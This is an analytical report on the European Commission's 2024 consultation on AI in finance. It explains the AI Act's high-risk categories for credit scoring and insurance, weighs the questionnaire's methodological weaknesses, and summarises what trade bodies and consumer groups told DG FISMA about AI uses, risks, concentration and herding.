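# The European Commission's 2024 consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector

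## Why the Commission asked, and the law behind the questions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, ran a targeted consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector from 18 June to 13 September 2024. The consultation was a questionnaire from the Directorate-General for Financial Stability, Financial Services and Capital Markets Union (DG FISMA), the Commission department responsible for EU rules on banks, insurers, funds and securities markets. The department wanted to know how financial firms use AI, what benefits and risks they see in it, and what help they need to apply the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. That law came into force on 1 August 2024, about halfway through the consultation.

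A targeted consultation seeks answers from the groups a subject concerns rather than from the general public. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector* (2024), DG FISMA invited "all financial services stakeholders including companies and consumer associations", and particularly welcomed answers from firms that provide or use AI systems. Consumer associations could answer, but the consultation was designed for respondents who were developing AI applications or planning to develop or use them. The questionnaire has three parts, covering AI in finance generally, particular uses in each sector, and the AI Act. National supervisors passed the invitation on. Spain's securities supervisor, the CNMV, did so in its *Targeted Consultation on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2024) and also asked respondents to send it a copy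 of their answers.

### What DG FISMA wanted, and what it ruled out

DG FISMA said it wanted to learn how AI is used in practice across financial services, assess market developments and risks, and improve how firms and authorities apply the AI Act and existing financial rules. The consultation document rules out policy work that would create "new duplicative requirements" for AI in finance, or requirements that could stifle innovation. It also leaves competition policy aside, although one question concerns market concentration.

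In a disclaimer on the front page of the same document, however, the Commission services wrote that the responses would guide the Commission in preparing, "if considered appropriate, a formal Commission proposal", which is the first step towards a new EU law. This wording is standard and is weak evidence that the Commission intended to legislate. Read strictly, it is also consistent with the stated aim, because DG FISMA ruled out only requirements that duplicate others or hold back innovation, and kept for itself the decision about which requirements would do so. In its August 2024 briefing *AI in finance*, Freshfields thought it too early to predict whether legislation would follow.

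Press coverage was more alarmed. On launch day, Schickler and Kroet reported for Euronews, in *Commission probes AI finance risk as it finalises sweeping new law*, that officials feared bias, panic or bad advice. The panic would come from herding, where many firms act alike at once because they rely on similar systems. The bad advice would come from hallucinations, the false or nonsensical answers that language models sometimes produce. The reporters used car insurance as an example of bias. The EU's highest court had barred insurers from charging men more, but a pricing algorithm might still charge people of one gender or race more, with no human able to explain why.

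It is hard to tell how far officials held these fears themselves, because much of the evidence is the wording of the questions. DG FISMA described herding as something that people often consider a risk, and asked whether AI had increased it. It asked whether firms could reconcile robo-advice, meaning financial advice from an automated system, with the law on investment advice if the model sometimes hallucinates. It also asked about collusion between trading algorithms, so it had presumably given that danger some thought, though asking about a danger is weaker than asserting it. Mairead McGuinness, then the commissioner for financial services, sounded calmer in the statement that Schickler and Kroet quoted, where she called the AI Act and existing financial rules "a solid basis to allow for technological innovation".

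### The workshops

In its launch notice, *Commission seeks input from industry on the use of artificial intelligence*, the European Commission announced a series of workshops alongside the questionnaire and linked both to guidance for the financial sector on applying the AI Act.

The European Commission's call for applicants, *AI in finance workshop series*, provided for three workshops in autumn 2024. DG FISMA was to host them with the AI Office (the Commission body that oversees the AI Act), national supervisors and the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA). Selected companies would present their AI projects and discuss recent developments with the authorities.

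The announcements differ slightly on who could apply to the workshops. The launch notice addressed both the consultation and the workshops to all financial stakeholders, but the call itself was open only to financial companies developing AI tools. The French securities supervisor, the AMF, described a similar group in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), where it encouraged firms with concrete AI projects, built in-house or with outside providers, to apply by 26 July. The workshops would be held online between September and December to collect practical experience and identify the regulatory problems that came with it. Consumer associations could therefore fill in the questionnaire but could not apply to the workshops through the call.

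The AI Office's presence among the hosts mattered because, as the Freshfields lawyers pointed out, it was drafting the guidelines on the AI Act, while DG FISMA was responsible for any follow-up to the consultation. The AI Office belongs to a different department, DG CNECT, so most of the officials hearing about the financial sector's difficulties would not write the guidelines.

### The AI Act in outline

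The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to every sector of the economy. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached political agreement on it in December 2023. DG FISMA still called the Act "upcoming" in parts of the questionnaire, and no firm had yet had to apply it when respondents answered.

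Software falls under the Act's rules on AI systems only if it fits the legal definition. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy, may go on adapting after release, and "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. That result must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The most important criterion is inference. A model that has learned from past loans which applicants tend to default meets it, but a program that rejects every applicant below an income set by a manager does not, because a person wrote the rule. Adaptation is optional, so a model frozen after training can still meet the definition. Many older statistical tools in banks and insurers fall between these two cases, and DG FISMA asked respondents whether they could tell if their own systems met the definition.

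The Act then sorts uses of AI by risk. In Fimin (2024), in *EU AI Act*, slides for a November seminar at the Bank of Finland, DG FISMA's speaker set out four levels:

| Level | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment | Banned |
| High risk | Sorting job applicants | Allowed if the system meets set requirements and passes an assessment before release |
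| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Allowed if people learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or no risk | Most other uses | No restrictions |

The risk levels can overlap, so a high-risk system may also be subject to transparency requirements. In the European Commission's consultation document, DG FISMA gave robo-advice as an example of a use that is not high-risk but where customers must know that they are talking to a machine.

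For high-risk uses, the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also register the system in an EU database and monitor its performance after release. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and report serious incidents. People affected by a decision must be told that a high-risk system played a part in it, and can ask for an explanation. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer. Fimin also listed a duty for deployers in credit scoring and in life and health insurance to assess, before first use, how the system could affect people's fundamental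 rights. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) notes that the EU has since moved the date to 2 December 2027.

General-purpose AI models have separate rules. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products, such as the language models behind chatbots. The duties fall mainly on the companies that make the models, which must document them for the firms that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Models with "systemic risks" carry heavier duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. A model falls in this class if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if the AI Office designates it on other grounds. An insurer that builds a customer chatbot on another company's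 model mostly benefits from these rules, because it depends on the documentation. If the same insurer uses the model to price life policies, the resulting system is high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of which model it uses.

### The two high-risk uses in finance

The Act lists two uses in the financial sector as high-risk:

1. evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, except where the AI system serves to detect financial fraud;
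2. risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons in life and health insurance.

A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. The legislators singled out these uses because a wrong answer can harm someone's livelihood. Recital 58, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lists financial exclusion and discrimination among the possible consequences.

The limits of both uses were open to interpretation in 2024, and the Commission clarified them only two years later, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, scoring a company for a loan falls outside the first use, even when the owner personally backs the loan. Sole traders count as natural persons, but a system that looks only at their business data does not evaluate them as such. The credit must also give access to something essential.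 Ordinary loans, mortgages and credit lines qualify, while premium credit cards and borrowing against one's own securities do not. The lender does not have to run the system itself. *Essential Services*, a Commission page of worked examples, treats a credit agency as in scope when it passes its scores to others for decisions on loans, housing or telephone contracts.

Under the fraud exception, a system whose main purpose is detecting fraud stays out of the high-risk class, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. A typical example is a tool that spots forged income statements. Anti-money-laundering systems do not qualify for the exception, because other EU law governs that work and the Commission does not treat it as financial fraud. They are out of scope anyway, unless the firm also uses them to judge creditworthiness.

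In insurance, risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover and on what terms, and pricing means setting the premium. The high-risk category also includes private long-term care insurance and personal pensions, but not car or home insurance. It excludes claims handling too, although a refused claim can hurt a patient as much as a refused policy. The car insurance algorithm that Schickler and Kroet used to illustrate the danger of bias is therefore not a high-risk system, even though the law requires drivers to buy car insurance.

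Once a system's purpose is on the list, firms have few ways to avoid the high-risk category. Adding a human reviewer does not change the category. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare an assessment. But a system that profiles people cannot be exempt, so one that scores them is unlikely to qualify.

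### How financial law already covers AI

Most AI in finance is used for neither of the two listed purposes, but it is still subject to EU financial services law, which regulates what firms do, mostly regardless of the technique they use. Recital 158 of the AI Act states that the internal governance and risk management rules for financial institutions apply to their services "including when they make use of AI systems".

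DG FISMA gave the example of a trading algorithm. An investment firm might train a model on past prices and let it place, change and cancel share orders without a trader approving each one. Such tools are common. Eurofi's *AI Act key measures and implications for financial services* (2024), a briefing from a European financial think tank, gives an estimate that half of trading firms use AI. The model is an AI system under the Act's definition, but the high-risk duties do not apply because it does not score borrowers or price life insurance. Two older sets of rules do apply. Under MiFID, the EU's directive on markets in financial instruments, a firm that trades by algorithm must have risk controls and trading limits that prevent faulty orders, and must notify its supervisor that it trades in this way. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, orders that give a false or misleading picture of supply,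 demand or price can amount to manipulation, whether a person or a program sent them. The firm is responsible for the orders in either case. These rules fit less well when several learning algorithms develop something like collusion without anyone instructing them to, which DG FISMA also asked about.

Both the AI Act and financial law apply to the two high-risk uses, and the Act contains provisions to stop firms from doing the same work twice. Banks and insurers normally answer to their existing financial supervisor under the Act too, although a member state may choose another authority in justified cases. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The EU AI Act and respective regulation of financial services*, a financial institution may keep a high-risk system's technical documentation and automatic logs among the records that financial law already requires (Articles 18(3) and 19(2)). As a deployer,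 it can meet its duty to monitor the system by complying with the financial rules on internal governance (Article 26(5)). These provisions do not cover credit bureaus that EU financial services law does not regulate, so a bank and a bureau could run the same scoring model under different arrangements. Fimin used credit bureaus as the example of firms that face the full set of AI Act rules.

While the consultation ran, it was still unclear how much the AI Act would add to the rules banks already followed. In *AI @ EBA*, presented at the Bank of Finland seminar, the EBA's Rimmanen (2024) described the Act as a general law that complements banking rules and said that existing financial legislation mostly covers its requirements. This view was provisional because the EBA had not finished comparing the two sets of rules in detail. BETTER FINANCE (2024), a federation that represents investors and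 users of financial services, accepted in its response that AI in finance must already comply with MiFID and the market abuse rules, but still saw a need for clarity about all the uses that the AI Act does not class as high-risk.

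## What the questionnaire asked and what it could measure

The European Commission's consultation document contains 91 numbered questions. Part 1, on AI in finance generally, covers questions 1 to 32. Part 2 consists of question 33, where respondents tick the sectors in which they use AI, and 48 questions in six sector modules. Questions 34 to 43 concern the AI Act. Respondents filled in only the modules for the sectors they ticked, so a firm active in one sector was asked 50 to 54 questions.

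DG FISMA said it would count only answers submitted through its online form, which differs slightly from the consultation document. The form adds a "don't know" option to yes-or-no questions. It also swaps the numbers of questions 33 and 34, which can confuse anyone comparing published answers.

### The general questions

| Topic | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 1–6 | Current and planned use, good and bad experiences, new processes, in-house development, tools |
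| Benefits | 7–8 | Scores for ten benefits, main advantages |
| Challenges and risks | 9–12 | Scores for 17 challenges, main obstacles, a ranking of eight risks, market concentration and herding |
| Compliance burden | 13–14 | Whether AI can reduce reporting work or help firms follow several sets of rules, for example by converting accounts from a national standard to the international one |
| Data access | 15–19 | Missing datasets, hurdles, the EU Data Hub (a data-sharing tool for supervisors and firms), policies to encourage data exchange |
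| Business model | 20–22 | Whether AI has changed it, what AI improves and what it cannot improve |
| General-purpose AI | 23–27 | Use, large-scale adoption, data needs, new opportunities and risks, areas of greatest potential |
| Governance | 28–29 | AI strategies and risk controls for uses that are not high-risk |
| Forecasts | 30–32 | Expected developments, services most affected, anything else |

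In the document, 16 of these 32 questions are open-ended, 13 have tick boxes, mostly with room for an explanation, and three are grids to fill in with scores.

The answer to Question 1, on whether the respondent uses AI, depends on what the respondent counts as AI. DG FISMA used the AI Act's definition, under which a model can qualify even if it stops learning after release. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) nevertheless wrote in its response that machine learning may not fully count as AI if it results in a static algorithm. An insurer that shares this view would not count a pricing model that it trained once and then froze, while a competitor with the same model might.

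Other terms caused similar trouble. ICMA (2024), a trade body for the international bond markets, suggested that DG FISMA define "in-house" in question 5, because some firms customise a model they bought and others build one from scratch. The examples of tools in question 6 overlap, so a bank with a single chatbot could truthfully name four of them. A large language model is a neural network, which is a kind of machine learning, and all three can process natural language.

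Question 8 concerned the main advantages "in the development of your AI applications". On the European Commission's form, the European Financial Planning Association (EFPA), which sets standards for financial advisers, took this to mean the advantages of building AI instead of buying it, such as saving on licence fees. FIA and FIA EPTA (2024), which represent derivatives markets and firms that trade with their own money, wrote about how AI benefits financial markets in general. Both readings are reasonable, but adding the answers together would not make sense.

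The five questions on general-purpose AI fit together better. DG FISMA asked whether firms use such models or plan to within two years and, if not, what they would use instead. The question about data is useful because these models could either reduce or increase firms' need for it. FIA and FIA EPTA pointed out that the models can translate or summarise without further training, but may do much better on financial tasks if firms tune them on contracts or customer queries. Question 27, on where the models have most potential, is less precise. DG FISMA asked about the short, medium and long term without defining them, so EFPA took them to mean one to two years, three to five years, and more than five years.

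### The sector modules

| Module | Questions | Asked only in this module |
|---|---|---|
| Banking and payments | 7 | None |
| Market infrastructure | 7 | None |
| Securities markets | 11 | Herding, interacting trading algorithms, two questions on robo-advice |
| Insurance and pensions | 8 | How to avoid biased outcomes |
| Asset management | 8 | AI used by outside contractors |
| Other | 7 | None |

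The same seven questions appear in every module and account for 42 of the 48. They cover what the respondent uses AI for, the opportunities, the risks, the main barrier, the effect on bias, the effect of general-purpose AI, and who develops the systems. Most modules begin with typical uses and the relevant laws. For banks, DG FISMA's examples include early warning of mass deposit withdrawals. For market infrastructure (exchanges and the systems that clear and settle trades), DG FISMA cites ESMA's view that AI was not yet in wide use but was emerging in tasks such as predicting which trades will fail to settle.

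DG FISMA invited respondents to list all their uses of AI, but its recurring questions then asked about the risks and barriers in "your use case", in the singular. The AAE listed ten areas, from chatbots to pricing. When a respondent with that many uses names opacity as a risk, the reader often cannot tell which use it had in mind.

In question 12, DG FISMA described many firms relying on a few AI providers and asked whether respondents saw a risk of "market concentration and/or herding behavior". These can occur separately. Banks that rent models from the same company could still trade differently because each adds its own data and strategy, while banks with different suppliers could all sell the same shares at once if those suppliers trained their models on the same price history. A yes could refer to either risk, and the online form's box for explaining a yes mentions only concentration.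 ICMA wrote about the limited choice of providers but did not discuss herding.

Securities 8 is a more precise question about whether AI has increased the risk that trading algorithms with similar calibrations, meaning similar settings, dominate trading. But a trading firm can only guess at its competitors' models, so a supervisor that can compare orders across firms is in a much better position to answer.

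Securities 9, on interacting algorithms, combines two different failures. The first is collusion. Two algorithms that quote prices might each learn that the other will match any better price, and both might settle on prices that are bad for customers, although nobody told them to cooperate. The second is a sudden loss of liquidity, when it becomes hard to buy or sell. If many algorithms stop trading whenever prices behave unusually, they may all withdraw just when sellers most need buyers. A yes again covers both failures, though they need different remedies. Collusion falls under market abuse rules, while trading halts and limits can help with a liquidity crisis. Firms also had little incentive to suggest that their own algorithms might be colluding.

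Securities 10 is only about whether robo-advice based on general-purpose AI can comply with the law on investment advice, so it is easy to answer yes. Securities 11, on the precautions that firms will take, is more informative. A firm might, for example, let a conventional program choose the investments and use the language model only to explain the choice. That would stop the model from inventing a recommendation, although it could still explain one wrongly. However, Securities 11 is worded as if the respondent will offer robo-advice.

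Question Insurance 6 concerns how insurers can ensure that AI outcomes "are not biased", but DG FISMA did not define bias. Suppose people in one district cost a health insurer €600 a year on average and people in another cost €400. Premiums that follow expected costs will be higher in the first district, and if many more migrants live there, migrants will also pay more on average. The insurer may call this unbiased because everyone pays for their own risk, while a consumer group may call it biased because migrants pay more. Each could describe a sound method for avoiding what it considers bias, but the two methods would conflict.

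Pension funds share the insurance module and have no question of their own. The module's introduction mentions the EU rules on workplace pension funds, but Insurance 6 addresses only "insurers", and the suggested uses include underwriting and claims management. The module fits pension funds poorly. PensionsEurope (2024), which represents them, explained that many workplace schemes are collective and standardised, and that its sector deals with members and beneficiaries more than with customers making choices. DG FISMA could still separate these respondents afterwards, because "pension provision" has its own box in the section on field of activity.

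Fund managers often delegate work such as choosing investments to other companies. In Asset management 8, DG FISMA asked whether managers check how much those companies will use AI. The responses help readers judge how reliable other answers are, including those to question 1, because a manager that does not check cannot know how much its funds depend on AI. Banks and insurers also outsource work, but DG FISMA did not ask them this question.

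### Scores and yes-or-no answers

In question 7, respondents score ten benefits "from most significant (10) to least significant (1)". Because there are as many scores as benefits, some respondents will rank the benefits, using each number once, and others will rate each benefit separately and repeat numbers. PensionsEurope rated them, giving three nines and two threes. Question 9 uses the same ten-point scale for 17 challenges, so respondents cannot rank them without ties. DG FISMA used the word "rank" only in question 11, on eight risks, where 8 is the highest.

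A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. A bank considers fraud detection the greatest benefit of AI and cost savings the fifth greatest, while an insurer puts them in the reverse order. Both consider their top five benefits almost equally valuable. Each gives its first choice 10 either way, but gives its fifth choice 6 if it ranks the benefits and 9 if it rates them.

| How they fill in the form | Average for fraud detection | Average for cost savings |
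|---|---|---|
| Both rank | 8 | 8 |
| Both rate | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Bank ranks, insurer rates | 9.5 | 8 |
| Bank rates, insurer ranks | 8 | 9.5 |

The opinions are the same in all four rows, yet either benefit can come out ahead. More respondents would not solve this if, for example, banks tended to rank the benefits and insurers tended to rate them. If whether respondents ranked or rated had nothing to do with their opinions, the order of the benefits would probably stay the same, but the averages would still depend on the share who did each.

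Ranking also hides how strongly people feel. The ten scores in a complete ranking always average 5.5, whether the respondent thinks AI is transforming finance or doing almost nothing for it. For the same reason, question 11 can show which risks worry respondents more than others, but not whether they think AI is dangerous. DG FISMA could correct some of these problems by comparing only the order of the scores within each individual form. Outsiders could not do this from a published table of averages.

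Some of the items are also poor. Question 7 lists automation as a benefit in itself, as the source of cost savings and, in effect, again as "streamlined processes", so a respondent ranking the benefits has to spread one opinion over three places. Question 9 includes "Innovation: the ability to leverage on combining AI with other technologies", which is hardly a challenge, so a score of 10 might mean that innovation is difficult or that it is important. Question 11 mixes risks to single firms with risks to society, which is why the AAE called the ranking "somehow challenging". The question's grid also has no "don't know" column, so respondents without a view had to guess or leave it blank.

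A more obvious flaw is that a yes to some of the yes-or-no questions is ambiguous. In Securities 5, DG FISMA asked whether AI can reduce bias and discrimination "or increase them", so a yes could mean reduce, increase or both. In the consultation document, this question is open-ended in the other modules, which avoids the problem. But on the online form it has yes, no and "don't know" boxes, both in the five modules on the copy that BETTER FINANCE published and in the "Other" module that EFPA completed, so the ambiguity extends beyond Securities. The recurring question on whether general-purpose AI has opened "new possibilities or risks" is also ambiguous, because a yes could be praise or a warning. Readers can tell what respondents meant only from their written explanations.

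### Who fills in such a form

DG FISMA took answers from those who chose to respond, rather than drawing a sample of financial firms. A bank with several AI projects and a team that follows EU law had far more reason to work through 50 questions than a small lender with neither. AI use is therefore probably more common among respondents than among financial firms as a whole, but the size of the difference is unknown. More answers from the same kinds of firm would not correct this.

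Trade bodies complicate the count further. AMAFI's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2024) is one response from a French association with more than 170 members. If each response counts once, those members together count as much as a single bank. A large bank might also count several times, once for itself and again through each association it belongs to. Associations also tend to smooth out differences between their members. AAE's *Consultation on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2024) credits a working group, four member associations and three board reviewers, and with so many contributors, one firm's unusual but informative experience may be left out.

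It is also unclear what an association means when it ticks a box about "your organisation". PensionsEurope ticked that it already uses AI, then wrote that AI use in the pensions sector was "rather limited". EFPA answered yes to deploying AI for new processes because financial advisers were "highly likely" to do so in the future. Several associations gave few or no scores in their published answers. ICMA left all three grids empty, FIA and FIA EPTA omitted them, and PensionsEurope marked "don't know" for all 17 challenges. AEIP's *Input to targeted consultation on AI in the financial sector* (2024), from an association of jointly managed social protection bodies, does include scores for question 7. Any averages would come from a smaller and different group than the written answers.

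Consumer groups had many concerns but few suitable places to raise them. DG FISMA asked nothing about customers' own experiences, such as whether a bank had explained why it refused a loan. BETTER FINANCE left most of the questions for AI users blank and put many of its concerns about customers under question 10, which was about obstacles to developing "your AI applications". Counting the answers to that question would make worries about unfair treatment look like complaints from developers.

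Open answers avoid the problem with scores but are hard to count. A respondent who does not mention herding may have no concern about it or may have run out of space. The form allows 5,000 characters per answer, and several of EFPA's answers break off mid-sentence. The wording of the form also influenced what people wrote. In its answer to question 2, an open question, the AAE described the benefits of automation and security in almost the same words as the options in question 7. A count of mentions of "real-time alerts" would therefore include some that repeat DG FISMA's own phrase.

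Firms may also have held back, since one with a faulty credit model, for example, had good reason not to describe it. The introduction promised that any information used would not relate to an identifiable financial institution, but later in the form DG FISMA told respondents that the Commission would publish all contributions. Even the "anonymous" setting hid only the name of the person who filled in the form, not the organisation's name.

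These weaknesses matter much less when the aim is to find out what exists. One credible description is enough to show that a use is real, and open questions can reveal uses that officials had not thought of. PensionsEurope described AI that forecasts staff turnover for employers and reminds them to send overdue data, neither of which appears among DG FISMA's examples for insurance and pensions. Likewise, if one bank explains why it cannot tell whether an old statistical model falls under the AI Act, the Commission learns where its guidance needs to be clearer, even if no other bank raises the point. To learn how many banks are in that position, the Commission would need a representative sample, or supervisors who can require every bank to answer.

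## Who answered, and what they said about uses, benefits and risks

The Commission appears never to have published its findings from the consultation. DG FISMA had promised a report only "depending on the progress made". The European Commission's consultation page, as stored on 5 May 2026, lists just the consultation document and a privacy statement, with no number of respondents and no contributions, although the Commission had told respondents on the form that it would publish them all. The European Commission's page on the workshops has no results either. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), its reply to a resolution on AI in finance, mentions neither the consultation nor a report on it, although the reply was an obvious place to cite any findings. DG FISMA may still have used the answers internally.

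The Actuarial Association of Europe's *DG FISMA Consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector* (2024), a note dated 2 October and subtitled "Summary of Key Messages", summarises the association's own reply, though it is easy to mistake for an official summary. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what respondents published themselves.

### The known respondents

At least 14 responses are publicly known:

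- **Banks and securities markets:** AFME (2024), which represents wholesale banks; ICMA, for the bond markets; and AMAFI, for French market firms.
- **Derivatives and trading:** a joint response from FIA and FIA EPTA.
- **Insurance and pensions:** Insurance Europe (2024), the federation of national insurance associations; PensionsEurope; and AEIP.
- **Payments:** the Electronic Money Association's *EC targeted consultation of AI in finance* (2024).
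- **Technology firms:** CCIA Europe's *Targeted Consultation on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2024).
- **Professions:** AAE, for actuaries; EFPA (2024), for financial planners; and ACCA's *EU's targeted consultation on AI in the financial sector*, for accountants.
- **Retail investors:** BETTER FINANCE.
- **Think tanks:** the Hermes Center for European Studies, which announced that it had responded.

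Nine of the 14 come from associations of firms, funds or similar institutions, and only one from a group that represents customers. None comes from a single bank or insurer, or from an association of retail banks or fund managers. Exchanges and clearing houses appear only as members of FIA, alongside the firms that trade on them.

These groups may have answered without publishing their responses. Trade bodies have a reason to publish, because members want to see the work done for them, but banks gain little by describing their AI projects in public. The responses DG FISMA holds are probably more varied than those collected here.

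### Where firms use AI

Most of the uses that market firms described are mundane. According to FIA and FIA EPTA, early uses tend to be in work that customers don't see. Software extracts data from documents, summarises research reports, translates German into English and turns technical requirements into draft code. Compliance teams use AI to search emails and voice recordings for anomalies, and to reduce the number of false alarms that staff have to check. In trading, models estimate a security's fair price or its implied volatility, which is the size of the price swings implied by option prices.

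Insurers use AI more directly with customers. Insurance Europe gave the example of a policyholder who uploads photos of the damage shortly after an accident. An image-recognition system analyses them, and a repair decision and cost estimate can follow within minutes. The policyholder can ask for a review. Some car insurers also monitor how customers drive and offer discounts on that basis.

AAE reported that insurers had adopted AI quickly in pricing but more slowly in reserving (estimating how much money to set aside for claims), despite many academic papers on the subject. Insurers prefer to build their own pricing models because these are commercially sensitive. They more often turn to outside suppliers for tools against money laundering and cyberattacks. AAE added that, for many insurers, AI had not changed the core business of pooling risks.

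FIA and FIA EPTA, ICMA and Insurance Europe all named efficiency as a benefit, but none said how much time or money AI had saved. BETTER FINANCE hoped instead for chatbots that explain a product in more detail than the summary EU law requires, and for tools that show an investor's scattered assets in one place. It said many retail investors felt they had not yet fully seen such benefits.

Supervisors' surveys offer a partial check on these accounts. According to Eurofi, a 2024 EIOPA report found that 50% of the non-life insurers surveyed and 24% of the life insurers used AI. Car and home insurance are non-life business, so much of this use probably fell outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The figures do not distinguish an insurer with one chatbot from an insurer that prices every policy with AI, and they are more than two years old, so the shares are probably higher now. Eurofi also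 cites a McKinsey survey in which 91% of financial companies were assessing or using AI. That figure is a poor measure of adoption, because it includes companies that were only assessing AI and might reject it.

The European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025) is a political resolution and gives no percentages for AI use, but it draws on an EBA questionnaire from autumn 2024, EIOPA's report and an ESMA study of investment funds. It agrees with the trade bodies that most uses streamline back-office work. It also describes the use of AI to judge people's creditworthiness as "prevalent and increasing". The 14 known responses are weakest on this use. They express plenty of concern about credit scoring but include very little from the lenders that do it, since no association of retail banks is among them.

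### What holds firms back

ICMA described an obstacle that the questionnaire's list of challenges mentions only briefly. A firm often cannot tell in advance how productive a new AI application will be, so it does not know how much to spend on it. Because the cost of meeting regulatory requirements is more certain than the benefit, such a project is hard to justify to management, even if it would have paid off.

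A shortage of skilled people was a more common complaint, reported by AAE, Insurance Europe, and FIA and FIA EPTA. AAE said it is rare to find someone who understands the technology, the regulation and the insurance business. It also said that managers put daily business and regulatory deadlines first, so AI projects wait until somebody has spare time.

Respondents disagreed about whether firms need outside data to develop AI. FIA and FIA EPTA wrote that their members had enough internal data to develop AI applications, though the industry might benefit from more data later. AAE called outside data crucial, particularly for smaller insurers that have too few customers to train a good model. It complained that car manufacturers were moving towards a monopoly over data from connected vehicles, and that rules can prevent insurers from storing recordings of customer calls to train generative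 AI.

Firms could remedy this by sharing data, but those with the most data have the least reason to do so. Insurance Europe wanted any sharing scheme to compensate the original holder. AAE warned that open personal data in health insurance could let competitors pick out the healthiest customers and leave the original insurer with the rest. Insurance Europe also proposed federated learning, which avoids some of these problems. Each insurer trains a shared model on its own records and shares only the resulting model updates, not the records. Insurers could build a better fraud detector this way without showing one another their claims. ICMA found that few of its members had heard of the EU Data Hub, the Commission's own data-sharing tool.

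The two insurance respondents also disagreed on whether AI could convert accounts from a national standard to the international one. AAE thought it could help, and described an Italian insurer whose system proposes and explains each adjustment. Insurance Europe did not consider this feasible because AI lacks insight into the detailed internal data that the recalculations require. An insurer could partly resolve that objection by giving the system the data. AAE's own reservation, that preparing accounts involves judgements people have to make and agree on, is harder to resolve.

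### General-purpose AI

FIA and FIA EPTA liked general-purpose models because firms no longer need to train a separate model for each task. AFME saw the most promise in service delivery, software development and operational efficiency. Insurance Europe said the main benefit so far was helping employees with daily tasks, and suggested that the models could later draft decisions for case handlers to review.

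Insurance Europe also said that general-purpose models are hard to test. An insurer can run a conventional fraud model on 1,000 old claims and count how many it classifies correctly, but a general-purpose model may answer the same question differently each time. Insurance Europe concluded that the usual accuracy measures do not work for these models and that people must supervise them more closely, though it expected better methods to appear. Its conclusion about measurement goes too far, because an insurer can get a usable error rate by asking each question many times and having experts grade the answers, although this takes more work.

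AAE was more worried about how the models affect the people using them. Staff may paste confidential information into tools their employer has not approved, and experts who lean on the models may lose the skills they need to notice a mistake. BETTER FINANCE looked outside the firms, at retail investors who already ask public chatbots about their money. It warned that the answers tend to be specific recommendations, when general information would be safer.

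Insurance Europe advised against making confident forecasts about AI. FIA and FIA EPTA anticipated AI agents, which carry out work in several steps on their own. Such agents have since become available, but in November 2025 the European Parliament noted that financial firms were still largely testing their applications of general-purpose models.

### How actuaries ranked the risks

AAE published a nearly complete ranking for question 11, with examples for most of the risks. It gave no number for financial stability, but 6 is the only rank left.

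| Risk | Rank (8 = highest) | AAE's example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8 | A software bug leads to wrong premiums |
| Consumer protection | 7 | A loan system favours some demographic groups |
| Financial stability | 6 | Trading algorithms worsen volatility |
| Reputational | 5 | A system rejects valid insurance claims |
| Market integrity | 4 | Someone uses an algorithm to trade ahead of other people's orders |
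| Investor protection | 3 | A model underestimates risk and encourages overinvestment |
| Liquidity | 2 | None |
| Market | 1 | None |

The order reflects what actuaries do. They work mostly with premiums and claims, where a faulty model does immediate damage, and less with trading. A securities firm might well rank market integrity higher.

### Concentration and herding

Every respondent that published a view on concentration saw at least some risk in relying on a few AI providers, but they differed on where it lay. FIA and FIA EPTA thought the risk was greatest for specialised applications, which have few suppliers. ICMA saw a risk to competition but expected competition law to deal with most of it. Insurance Europe thought low barriers to entry in AI development might balance the risk, and was more concerned about cloud computing, which a few international companies dominate. It opposed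 EU requirements that would narrow the choice of cloud services further.

As a remedy, Insurance Europe suggested that firms use several AI providers or build their own tools. This helps if one provider fails or raises its prices, but it helps less if the providers all run on the same cloud, and Insurance Europe itself said that the shortage of suppliers is in cloud services. AAE cited the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a faulty update from one security company crashed computers around the world. The incident did not involve AI, but it is good evidence of how far a single supplier's mistake can spread.

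The concern about herding rests more on reasoning. AAE thought herding could affect insurance prices if many insurers used the same system. Suppose three insurers license the same model, which overestimates flood risk in a town. All three raise their premiums there, and a homeowner who shops around finds no better offer. If each insurer had its own model, the errors would probably differ and competition would expose them. AAE saw a similar danger in synthetic data (artificial data that imitates real records) because few companies are likely to supply it.

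BETTER FINANCE extended the argument to trading and credit scoring, and then to customers, who may all follow AI in the same direction if they regard it as a neutral guide. Elsewhere in its response, however, it counted the "perceived objectivity" of robo-advice as a benefit, because it may ease people's concerns about biased human advisers. Both effects can be real, since the same trust that brings nervous savers into the market could lead thousands of them to leave it on the same day.

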